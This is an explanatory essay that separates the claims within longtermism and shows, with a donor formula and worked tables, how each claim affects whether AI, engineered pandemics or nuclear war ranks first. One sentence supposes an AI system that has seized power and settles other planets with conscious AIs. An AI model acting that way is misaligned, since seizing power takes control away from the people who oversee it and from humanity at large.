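# The separate claims within longtermism, and what each implies about which existential risks to prioritise

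## What does longtermism claim, and which separate beliefs does it combine?

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that making the long-term future go better should be one of our main moral priorities today. The long term here means thousands or millions of years, well beyond the decades over which people usually plan for climate change or poverty. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name in October 2017. MacAskill (2019) writes in *‘Longtermism’* that people who shared the concern had until then mostly described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of something about as bad.

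Proponents of longtermism describe it as a group of related views. MacAskill wanted a name for a "cluster of views", and Moorhouse (2021), in *Introduction to Longtermism*, calls it "a family of views". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), who edited the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism*, ask whether we should accept "some version" of it. People often encounter longtermism as a package of four beliefs: future people matter, humanity must not go extinct, this century is decisive, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the greatest danger. Some of these beliefs are ethical and some are empirical, and a person can hold any of them while doubting the others. Which ones a person holds affects whether they should prioritise AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

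### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Longtermism, without the qualifier, is the view that the far future is one key priority among others. MacAskill first used "longtermism" for the strong view but changed his mind, partly because he guessed that most people would find the weaker view attractive, whereas even defenders of the strong view find it unintuitive. He compared the weaker view to environmentalism, which holds that the environment is important but not that it must always come first. Some philosophers still use "longtermism" to mean the strong view.

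Strong longtermism is hard to state precisely. MacAskill's early definition said that an action's value depends primarily on its long-run effects, but he points out a flaw in it. Nearly all the value of every available action could lie in the far future, but in roughly equal amounts. The actions would then differ mainly in their near-term effects, so a sensible person would choose between them on that basis.

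In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) limit the axiological version of their claim, the one about value, to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends unrestricted money or how a person chooses a career. They argue that in these decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, say 100 years after the decision. They judge each option by the information available when someone chooses it, not by what happens afterwards.

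A claim about value does not settle what anyone ought to do. A person might agree that a donation to asteroid detection would do the most good and still think it permissible to spend the money on a daughter's education. The deontic version of strong longtermism adds that, in those same decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral prohibition applies and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. Their argument is compatible with an absolute ban on torture, or with a parent's right to save their own child first. Someone who denies that high stakes create duties of this kind can accept everything they say about value and still reject the deontic version.

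### The standard argument

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) lay out the usual case for the strong view, which they call the standard argument. They define an existential catastrophe as premature human extinction or another irreversible outcome that is similarly bad. A permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify, even if billions of people lived under it. Greaves and MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones.

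The argument also relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives.

The argument starts from the premise that nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology have raised the risk of existential catastrophe to worrying levels, and that for the first time in history people are creating technologies that could end humanity's entire future. Greaves and Tarsney call these dangers technological existential risks. The next premise is that society could reduce them significantly, for example by working to avoid war between great powers, developing safety tools for AI, or preparing for pandemics. Philanthropists could pay for such work, talented people could make careers of it, and policymakers could fund it or pass the necessary laws.

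The next claim is that the stakes are very large, because a catastrophe would take away the whole human future as well as the present generation, and that future might last millions or billions of years. Even a tiny reduction in risk therefore has a very large expected value. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if the future holds 10<sup>14</sup> lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>, is worth as much as saving a million lives.

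The fourth premise is that nearly all of this value lies far in the future. Greaves and Tarsney take 10<sup>16</sup> as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives and put only about 10<sup>8</sup> of those in the next 100 years, so the coming century holds 0.000001% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The 10<sup>8</sup> looks like a slip, since about 8 billion people are already alive. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>10</sup> lives per century for an Earthbound population. That figure raises the share to 0.0001%, which still easily supports the premise.

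In the last step, Greaves and Tarsney compare the far-future benefits of reducing technological risk with the most good that anyone could do within about a century, and they find the far-future benefits vastly greater. If some other action were even better, most of its benefits would also have to lie in the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill make this comparison by estimating the good done per $100. Their near-term benchmark is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of the number of future beings: a main one of 10<sup>24</sup>, a low one of 10<sup>18</sup>, and a restricted one of 10<sup>14</sup>, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no digital minds exist. On the main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety, pandemic preparedness or asteroid detection does far more good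 than $100 spent on bednets. On the restricted estimate, $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives if spent on AI safety, 0.02 lives if spent on pandemic preparedness, and 0.00003 lives if spent on asteroid detection.

If the future contains only 10<sup>14</sup> lives, AI is the only one of the three examples that meets the threshold. The AI estimate is also the least well supported. It assumes that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence guides estimates of this kind. These calculations therefore give someone who expects a future of this size and distrusts the AI estimate little reason to accept strong longtermism.

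### Five claims that can come apart

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley start from the observation that astronomically many people could live in the future, then add the moral claim that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens. Separating fact from ethics is useful, but each side still contains several different beliefs. The table divides longtermism into five claims. Its last column describes someone who accepts the claim in that row but rejects the one in the row below or, for the bottom row, the one at the top.

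| Claim | Content | Kind | Who could accept it and reject the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral-weight claim | The welfare of future people counts as much as that of people alive now | Ethical | Someone who wants whoever is born to live well, but sees no loss if nobody is born |
| Survival claim | Humanity's continued existence is very valuable, so extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves | Mixed | Someone who thinks extinction would be an immense loss, but that nobody can foresee which actions improve the far future |
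| Tractability claim | We can predictably change the far future for the better | Empirical | A donor who invests a fund for 300 years, expecting its later trustees to have better opportunities |
| This-century claim | People alive now can affect the long-term future far more than people who live later | Empirical | Someone who thinks this century decisive because of engineered pandemics, and ranks AI below them |
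| Risk-ranking claim | One particular existential risk, for example AI, deserves the most effort | Mixed | Someone who puts AI first to protect people alive today, and gives future people less weight |

The survival claim is mixed because it depends on an ethical question, whether adding happy people makes the world better, and a partly empirical one, whether future lives would be good. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so adding happy people does make the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. Greaves and Tarsney assume that extinction would be very bad in expectation and note that some philosophers disagree.

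Risk-ranking is mixed for a similar reason. It depends on facts, such as how likely a pandemic is and how much a given sum would reduce the danger, but also on a judgement of how bad each outcome would be. The two claims marked as empirical are not entirely free of ethics, because they use the idea of a better or worse future, but most of the disagreement about them is over what people can predict and control.

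Of the five claims, the standard argument depends only on the moral-weight claim, the survival claim (or a similar belief about other irreversible disasters) and the tractability claim. It does not require the this-century claim, because it compares the far-future good we can do now with the near-term good we can do now, and does not consider what people in 2300 might be able to do. The donor with the 300-year fund can therefore be a strong longtermist. The argument also does not require AI to rank first, except on the restricted estimate, where it depends on the AI figure.

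Definitions of longtermism differ in which of these beliefs they include. Greaves once suggested that longtermism should mean only that an outcome has the same value whenever it occurs. This is close to the moral-weight claim alone, so someone could be a longtermist while thinking that attempts to improve the far future are hopeless. MacAskill found this too broad because he wanted a word for people who think we should act. One minimal definition he proposed has three parts: future people matter just as much, society currently favours people alive today, and we should do something to correct that. If society came to care about the long term as much as it should, longtermism in this sense would stop being true, which he regards as a good result.

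MacAskill also separates concern for the long term from concern about existential risk. A person could work on extinction risk only for the sake of people alive today. Another could care about the far future and try to improve political institutions or moral values before any lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or rulers stay fixed for a very long time.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

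Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument for longtermism supports only what they call minimal longtermism. This is the view that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to technological existential risks. Expansive longtermism makes stronger claims about which interventions improve the far future, how many decisions depend on it, and how much money should go to improving it.

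An expansive longtermist thinks that there are many different ways to improve the far future greatly, and that reducing technological risk is just the clearest example. Greaves and Tarsney doubt this, because most attempts to shape the distant future depend on long, speculative chains of cause and effect, whereas extinction is permanent, so the benefit of preventing it does not fade in the same way. They acknowledge that risk reduction is itself a broad category that includes better forecasting and better health systems in poor countries. Outside that category, they find long-term philanthropic funds and space settlement the most plausible candidates. They are less impressed by faster economic growth, which may only bring humanity sooner to a level it would have reached anyway. They are very uncertain about attempts to permanently improve moral values or political institutions, since people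 have been pushing these in hundreds of competing directions for thousands of years.

Greaves and Tarsney point out that if targeted work on technological risk is the only effective option, it would be just as true, and more informative, to say that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on those risks. The word "longtermism" would then be misleading, because it groups many hopeless projects with a few extremely valuable ones and might lead donors to overrate the hopeless ones.

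The number of decisions matters because the standard argument covers only a few kinds. For example, a transport minister planning a city's buses cannot give the budget to AI safety researchers. An expansive longtermist can reply that almost every choice slightly alters something that matters in the long run, such as economic growth, education or norms of tolerance, and that even a slight effect becomes large when multiplied across a vast future. Greaves and Tarsney call this reasoning "suggestive but inconclusive". It works if reducing existential risk is ten billion times better than the best near-term charity, but may well fail if it is only a hundred times better. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case may be more robust for choices about how to design institutions than for individuals' choices.

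The amount of money at issue depends on the same ratio. Greaves and Tarsney use a simplified model in which the world spends only on present consumption and on reducing existential risk. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. They suppose that the world now spends 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on reducing the risk. If an extra dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which leaves about $3,570 per person per year for present consumption. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and they find reasonable grounds for that whole range.

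## How does each belief change which risk comes first?

Suppose a donor has $100 million to spend on reducing one catastrophic risk, and must choose between AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The donor's beliefs about future people, survival and tractability affect this choice in different ways, and a short formula helps to separate them. For any one risk, the good that the money does is:

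G = d(D + wLF)

- d is the amount by which the money cuts the probability of the catastrophe.
- D is the number of people alive now whom the catastrophe would kill.
- w is the weight the donor gives to a future life compared with a present one, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (equal weight).
- L is the share of the future's value that the catastrophe would destroy.
- F is the expected size of the future, in lives.

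G comes out in lives, so the donor can also compare it with what a health charity would achieve.

Two of these quantities, d and L, are easy to misread. The quantity d is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the proportion of that probability that the money removes, so a likely disaster that nobody can do much about has a low d. To define L, it helps to picture the future as the philosopher Toby Ord does in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. L is the share of that area that a catastrophe removes. For extinction, L is 1. For a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, L is an average over the possible outcomes. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that civilisation never recovers, and otherwise no lasting damage, L is 0.005.

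The moral-weight claim sets w. The survival claim concerns L and F, because someone who expects future lives to be barely worth living, or who sees no loss if they never begin, will not count extinction as the loss of F lives. The tractability claim concerns both d and whether anyone can foresee the long-run effects of preventing a disaster. A donor may be able to predict how many deaths a vaccine programme will prevent, but not whether the world of 2500 will be better for it. That donor has to drop wLF and rank the risks by d × D. As in the standard argument, the this-century claim does not affect the ranking. The risk-ranking claim is the result of the calculation.

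### When the size of the future cancels out

If a donor gives future lives substantial weight, wF may be in the trillions or far higher. The term wLF then dwarfs D for any catastrophe that would destroy a meaningful share of the future, and G is close to d × wLF. When the donor compares two risks, wF is the same on both sides and cancels:

G for AI ÷ G for pandemics ≈ (d × L for AI) ÷ (d × L for pandemics)

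So once wF is very large, increasing it further does not change the ranking. Someone who expects 10<sup>14</sup> future lives and someone who expects 10<sup>24</sup> should rank the risks the same way if they agree about d and L. Counting each future life as a hundredth of a present one would usually not change the ranking either.

The weight and size of the future matter much more when the donor compares extinction risk with other causes, such as malaria prevention, whose near-term benefits do not grow with F. Among risks, their only effect is to give preventing catastrophes that end the future higher priority over preventing those that kill many people but leave survivors. To show how strong this effect can be, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* quotes a thought experiment in which Derek Parfit compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone.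 With 8 billion people alive and w at 0, the war that kills everyone is worse by 80 million lives. If wF is 1 trillion and the survivors of the smaller war would recover fully, the difference is more than a trillion lives.

People who study existential risks often compare them by probability alone. According to *Total existential risk*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, this is usually reasonable because the differences in value between the outcomes are small compared with how far each falls short of a flourishing future. In other words, L is about 1 for all of them. This shortcut works for comparing two causes of extinction, but not for comparing extinction with a war that might leave billions alive. It also leaves out how much a donor's money would reduce each probability.

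*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a similar formula. It divides the cost of a programme by the life-years it would save, which are the number of attacks or outbreaks expected in a century, multiplied by the life-years lost in each and the proportion of the harm that the programme would prevent. In a model that extrapolates from past wars and terrorist attacks and counts future generations, preventing extinction by disease costs $18 to $50 per life-year. Discounting future benefits by 1% a year, which works much like a very small w, raises this to between $110,000 and $310,000, more than the $100,000 or so that rich countries usually accept in health care. Even with discounting, the paper finds preventing extinction to be better value than preventing attacks with few casualties.

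The cancellation fails if the donor gives different weights to different catastrophes. On a person-affecting view, w is 0 for extinction. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that some AI catastrophes would leave a very large population. A dictator might use superintelligent AI to entrench an ideology permanently, or an AI system that had seized power might settle other planets with vast numbers of conscious AIs. On many person-affecting views, it still matters how well those lives go. A donor with such a view might set w at 0 for an extinction-level pandemic and near 1 for a permanent AI tyranny, which would move AI up the ranking.

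### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose $100 million could cut either the probability of an AI catastrophe by 3 in 100,000 or the probability of a pandemic catastrophe by 5 in 10,000. The AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and destroy the whole future (L = 1). The pandemic would kill 800 million and destroy 0.5% of the future's value (L = 0.005).

| Assumptions | Good done by AI work, in lives | Good done by pandemic work, in lives |
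|---|---|---|
| Future lives have no weight (w = 0) | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| wF is 1 trillion | 30 million | 2.9 million |
| wF is 1 trillion, and AI work is 20 times less effective | 1.5 million | 2.9 million |
| wF is 1 trillion, and L for AI is 0.05 | 1.7 million | 2.9 million |

In this example, if future lives get no weight, pandemics come first because the money reduces their probability by much more. AI overtakes them once wF passes about 5.8 billion, which is less than the number of people alive today. Someone who expects 10<sup>14</sup> future lives would therefore put AI first even if they gave each one only a 17,000th of the weight of a present life. As wF grows further, AI's lead levels off at 12 to 1, the ratio of the two products d × L.

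In the last two rows, pandemics come first whatever weight future people get. AI's d × L falls below that of pandemics if AI work is 20 times less effective than the donor thought, or if L for AI is 0.05. Someone could set L that low even for a catastrophe that kills everyone, if they think the AI systems that replaced humanity would have lives worth nearly as much as ours. A committed longtermist who accepts either assumption should fund pandemic work.

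Both kinds of risk work can be compared with a good health charity. *Our Top Charities*, a list from GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 and $5,500 as of September 2025, so $100 million saves about 18,000 to 29,000 lives. Both kinds of risk work save more than that in the first row, but only because the invented numbers are generous. If AI work is 20 times less effective and future lives have no weight, it saves 12,000 lives, fewer than the charity. If wF is 1 trillion, the same work is worth 1.5 million lives, more than 50 times as much as the charity. The weight on future lives therefore reverses the comparison between AI work and the charity, while pandemic work stays ahead of AI work throughout.

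### Greaves and MacAskill's estimates

Greaves and MacAskill did this calculation with figures they thought defensible. They set w and L at 1 and left out D, which is tiny compared with the futures they considered. The table shows their results for $100 of spending at each of their three estimates of F. The last column shows how large wF must be for the spending to match bednets. It is calculated from their inputs but includes the 8 billion people alive today.

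| $100 spent on | F = 10<sup>24</sup> | F = 10<sup>18</sup> | F = 10<sup>14</sup> | wF needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion lives | 1 million | 100 | 17 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 140 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 90 quadrillion |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

The three kinds of risk work shrink in value by the same factor from one column to the next. That factor cancels when we compare them with each other, so their order stays the same and only their position relative to bednets changes.

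The asteroid figure has the firmest basis. Greaves and MacAskill start from a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide hits Earth in the next century. They assume such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would lower that chance by a twentieth. Finding all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion. *Summary*, Thornley's digest of their paper, gives the resulting cut in extinction risk as 1 in 300 billion.

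For pandemics, they assume a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century, which is the average of the two lower estimates from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models. They also assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. For AI, they again assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and that spending $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk.

These inputs put AI about 5,500 times ahead of pandemics. A factor of 22 comes from the higher probability of an AI catastrophe, and a factor of 250 comes from cost, since the same proportional reduction in risk takes $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. But the $1 billion is for carefully targeted AI work, while the $250 billion is for raising health systems around the world to minimum standards, which isn't designed to prevent extinction. Greaves and MacAskill therefore call the pandemic estimate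 very conservative. If a targeted $1 billion programme could also remove 1% of the pandemic risk, AI's lead would shrink to 22 to 1. With that same programme and the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range, a 1 in 50 chance of extinction, pandemics would lead by 20 to 1, although the 0.1% for AI is also meant to be conservative.

None of this weakens Greaves and MacAskill's argument. They needed only one way of helping the far future that does more good than bednets, and cautious lower estimates are enough for that. But their estimates can't be used to rank the risks, because they are more cautious about some risks than others.

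With the same inputs, the choice also depends heavily on w. If the AI catastrophe killed everyone and future lives had no weight, the AI programme would save a present life for about $12,500, roughly three times the cost with bednets. The pandemic programme would cost nearly $70 million per life, counting only the deaths it averts by preventing extinction. A donor who accepts these figures and cares only about people alive today should buy bednets.

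### How much of the future would a survivable disaster destroy?

L is close to 1 for extinction but very uncertain for nuclear war, and that uncertainty alone can determine where nuclear war ranks. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate L for nuclear war in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. They compared AI safety research with research on resilient foods, such as mushrooms and sugar made from wood, which could feed people if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun for years. They measured the damage from each catastrophe as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential and used the same limit on that potential for both, so F cancelled out.

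The model has two versions. One draws partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses inputs from Sandberg. For a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, L ranges from 1% to 90% in the survey version and from 5% to 10% in Sandberg's. For a disaster that cuts world food production by a tenth, it ranges from 0.03% to 40% in the survey version and from 0.001% to 0.1% in Sandberg's. If one person puts L for nuclear war at 1% and another puts it at 90%, the second will value preventing the war 90 times as much, even if they agree on its probability and on the moral weight of future people.

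The survey version gave about 86% confidence that even the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does more for the long-term future than money spent on AI safety. Sandberg's version gave about 95%. These results are weak evidence about today's priorities because all four researchers had ties to resilient-food research, though two had also published on AI safety, and the paper's example of AI becoming more general is GPT-3, a model from 2020. The paper's more durable finding is that a survivable disaster can compete with AI as a long-term priority if it is likely enough, is cheap enough to prepare for, and has a real chance of permanently derailing civilisation.

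Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, challenge the idea that L is small whenever some people survive. They accept that future welfare counts fully and that more of it is better, but dispute the demographic assumptions behind Parfit's comparison of the two wars. If the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 99% of people soon rebuilt the old population, little of the future would be lost. But if families had as many children as they would have had anyway, every later generation would also be 99% smaller, and L would be close to 0.99. On that assumption, a large w does little to favour extinction risks over nuclear war.

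### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each risk as if the others did not exist. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths study one problem with this. Humanity survives only by avoiding every extinction risk, so the benefit of reducing one depends on the chance of surviving the rest. Suppose there is an 80% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving pandemics. Cutting AI risk by one percentage point then raises the overall chance of survival by 0.99 points, while the same cut in pandemic risk raises it by only 0.8. Elga gives a case with a relative gap of about this size, 24%, but agrees that the gap is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

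Interactions can matter more when one danger makes another worse. *Systemic cascading and compound risks*, by ALLFED, a research organisation that works on feeding people through disasters, lists AI as a risk factor because it could heighten nuclear tensions and make bioweapons easier to build. Work on AI might therefore prevent some pandemics and wars, and a donor should include those benefits in the G for AI work. Disasters can also combine, and *Combination existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a nuclear war together with a pandemic, which might end humanity even if people could survive either one alone. A single L for nuclear war is too simple in that case, because the damage depends on what else goes wrong.

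Another simplification is that d describes one fixed sum, although the next $100 million will usually achieve less. For example, NASA's Spaceguard Survey spent $71 million up to 2012 and found nearly all the largest asteroids near Earth. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that, even if the future holds only 10<sup>14</sup> lives, each $100 of that money was worth 0.05 lives, twice as much as $100 spent on bednets. Further detection is worth well over a thousand times less per dollar. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar decline for plans to keep people fed if the world lost electric power. In one version of its model, confidence that this work is more cost-effective than AI safety falls from about 99% for the next dollar to about 50% for the 30 millionth.

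A ranking by G therefore shows where the next sum should go, but does not justify giving all the money to the top-ranked risk. In the invented example with wF at 1 trillion, AI leads by about ten to one. If returns are logarithmic, AI would lose that lead once its funding had grown about tenfold, with pandemic funding unchanged. The formula also leaves out the option of investing the money and spending it later. At 5% a year, $1 would grow to about $17,000 in 200 years.

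Finally, G counts only the good done by making a catastrophe less likely. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, call this existential impact and distinguish it from trajectory impact, the good done by improving the future if no catastrophe happens. In their example, governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. A donor who looked only at d × L would support the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither extinction nor authoritarian control.

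## Do future people count as much as people alive now?

The slogan "future people matter" combines two questions. Suppose a store of nuclear waste will leak in 500 years and kill people living nearby. One question is whether those deaths are as bad as similar deaths today. The other is whether it would be a loss if humanity had died out before the leak. The moral-weight claim addresses only the first question, since it concerns the welfare of people who will exist. The survival claim depends partly on whether it is good to add people who would otherwise never exist.

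### Discounting for time alone

A pure time preference gives welfare less weight solely because it occurs later. Economists also have other reasons to discount. A dollar will probably do less good for our descendants if they are richer than we are, and a benefit planned for the year 3000 may never arrive. These reasons concern how much welfare an action is likely to produce, so someone who accepts them can still give everyone's welfare equal weight.

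Welfare t years from now has a weight of (1 − r)<sup>t</sup> at an annual discount rate of r. Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* gives an example with a rate of 0.01%, so that each year's welfare counts 99.99% as much as that of the year before. This rate makes our interests more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as important as those of people in a million years. The table shows the effect of several rates. Its last column adds up the weights of all future lives, assuming that 100 million begin each year for a million years, which matches Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> lives.

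| Annual rate | Weight of a life in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years | Weighted size of the future, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 trillion |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 100 billion |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 10<sup>-44</sup> | 10 billion |
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.000000002 | about 10<sup>-88</sup> | 5 billion |

The last column gives wF in the donor's formula. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, AI safety work matches bednets only if wF is at least 17 billion, so the rate can be no higher than about 0.6%. In the invented comparison of AI and pandemic work, pandemic work takes priority once the rate passes about 1.7%.

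Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. A rate of 1% a year does defeat it, because most of the weight then falls within the next hundred years. But at 0.01% a year, 99% of the weight lies more than a century away, and spending on AI safety still does more good than spending on bednets.

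Most philosophers deny that distance in time matters in itself. Riedener imagines the universe freezing at midnight tonight for a thousand years, unnoticed, and then carrying on. Your partner's birthday would be a thousand years further off, but a present would be just as worth buying. Discounting future lives also looks worse when we are the future people. At 1% a year, someone in 1026 should have saved one neighbour rather than 23,000 people alive today.

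Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of academic economists with expertise in discounting agreed with a zero rate. Some economists infer a rate from market prices, which reflect how people trade present against later consumption. But impatience about our own spending is a poor guide to how we should weigh other people's lives.

### Partiality towards the present

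Parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and perhaps people alive now have a similar relationship to one another. Riedener discusses the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's version of this idea, which applies it to whole generations. Just as a woman is more closely related to her grandchildren than to her great-grandchildren, our generation may be more closely related to the next few generations than to remote ones, and perhaps ought to care more about the nearer ones.

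But kinship gives us no reason to care less about our descendants than about living strangers, since no descendant is less closely related to us than a contemporary with whom we share no family tie. We think we should care considerably about such strangers. A donor in London who buys bednets for families in Malawi is already helping strangers, and kinship gives that donor no reason to put less weight on people in the year 12,000. Riedener finds the same problem with gratitude, compensation and friendship, which can justify favouring some people over strangers but not caring less about anyone than about a stranger. Greaves and MacAskill find some accounts of partiality plausible, including one by the philosopher Kieran Setiya, but doubt that these would discount the future enough to undermine longtermism.

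Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about present strangers. One reason is that Riedener thinks it is inauthentic to work for goods you cannot appreciate, just as it is to compliment a chef on a soup you cannot taste. People in a million years may have kinds of art, friendship and virtue that we would not appreciate, and we cannot guess what these will be, so we can only want those people's lives to go well in the abstract.

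Riedener's other reason for caring less about far-future people is that helping them adds less meaning to our own lives. He imagines a sperm donor, Egan, and a woman, Djamila, who uses the donation and raises a happy daughter. The daughter's good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because the daughter's virtues and friendships reflect Djamila's care and character. Anyone who helps people living a million years from now is in roughly Egan's position.

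These arguments assume that a good life consists partly of things like friendship and achievement, and that these will take radically different forms in the future. If pleasure and freedom from pain are all that make a life good, we can appreciate them however distant the people are. Both arguments also concern the helper's life, and a drowning man's claim to rescue is not obviously weaker because the rescuer would find the rescue less meaningful. Riedener argues only against the strongest forms of longtermism and thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now. Floris (2026) reaches a similar position by arguing that distant future people have rights now, but less stringent ones than present people have, which rules out strong longtermism but leaves room for a moderate kind.

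### Is it good to add happy people?

The total view treats extinction as an enormous loss because it counts every happy life that would be missing. Person-affecting views start from the intuition that a couple does nothing wrong by choosing not to have a happy child, because nobody is worse off. Most people also think that a couple should not have a child if they know its life would be full of suffering. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. It is hard to explain, because if a child's future misery counts against creating it, we would expect its future happiness to count in favour.

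The asymmetry can also imply that we ought to let humanity die out. If humanity survives, some future people will certainly have terrible lives, for instance because of severe genetic diseases, and if good lives count for nothing, they can't outweigh the bad ones. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* sets out a view that avoids this conclusion. On this view, the good in a future life can justify creating that life but never oblige us to, whereas the misery in a bad life can oblige us not to create it. Happy lives can then justify letting humanity continue despite the miserable ones.

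A further difficulty is that any policy large enough to affect daily life changes who is born, because even a slight change in the timing of conception means a different sperm and egg, and so a different child. After a few centuries, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without the policy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that must either conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. If the people of those later centuries still have lives worth living, depletion is not worse for them, because under conservation they would never have existed. It is also better for people in the first two centuries. Yet most of us think depletion is the worse choice, a conflict known as the non-identity problem. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that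 Setiya and the philosopher Michael Plant use this reasoning against longtermism, arguing that favouring the present is better for some people and worse for nobody.

The non-identity problem makes the two questions about future people harder to separate. Suppose the decision to build the nuclear waste store changed who lives near it in 500 years, so that the people it poisons would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, they could not say that a different decision would have been better for them.

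Person-affecting views differ on depletion. A narrow view compares outcomes only for particular individuals, so it implies that depletion is no worse. A wide view pairs up the people in two outcomes, even when they are different individuals, and ranks the outcome in which they have better lives higher. Greaves and MacAskill explain that if one population is larger, a wide view typically pairs the smaller population with part of the larger one. It can therefore imply that depletion is worse without treating the absence of people as a loss.

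Thornley, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, argues that both kinds of view fail. Thornley treats them as views about how we may act, which allow us to create people with good lives but don't require it. An invented case with three options shows the problem for narrow views. You can create Ana alone, with a welfare of 20; Ben alone, with 80; or both, with 30 each. If the only options were Ana alone and Ben alone, a narrow view would allow either. With all three available, creating Ana alone seems wrong because she would be better off if you created both, and creating both seems wrong because Ben would be better off alone. A narrow view must either allow one of these apparent wrongs or accept that adding the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Ana alone, even though creating both is itself wrong.

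Wide views have a problem when the choice is split in two. Suppose Ben would have a better life than Ana. If you must create one of them, a wide view requires you to create Ben. But if you can create Ana or nobody on Monday, and Ben or nobody on Tuesday, you seem free to do either on each day. You could therefore create Ana and not Ben, which is the outcome the view forbids in a single choice. To prevent this, a wide view would have to imply that creating Ana on Monday gives you a duty to create Ben on Tuesday.

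A defender of narrow views can reply that extra options can change what is permissible in ordinary ethics too. Mogensen describes a train heading for five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone in front of it, which would stop the train but leave that person with a life barely worth living. But if you could also divert the train towards that same person, pushing them would be better for them than diverting it, and worse for nobody. Pushing then seems acceptable because you could have diverted the train, even though you should not divert it. If so, the narrow verdict on Ana and Ben is less strange than it looks. The reply does not help wide views, though, and a narrow view still has to accept that depletion is no worse than conservation.

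### What it costs to reject longtermism on ethical grounds alone

Many critics reject longtermism by denying utilitarianism or the total view, without looking closely at what people can do about the future. Wilkinson asks what else they would have to deny. He focuses on a very weak claim, In-Principle Longtermism, which is that in some possible case, an option with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the far future is better than a certain benefit to everyone alive now, even though success would mean that entirely different people live in the future. The claim is about value rather than duty, and it does not imply that anyone faces such a case.

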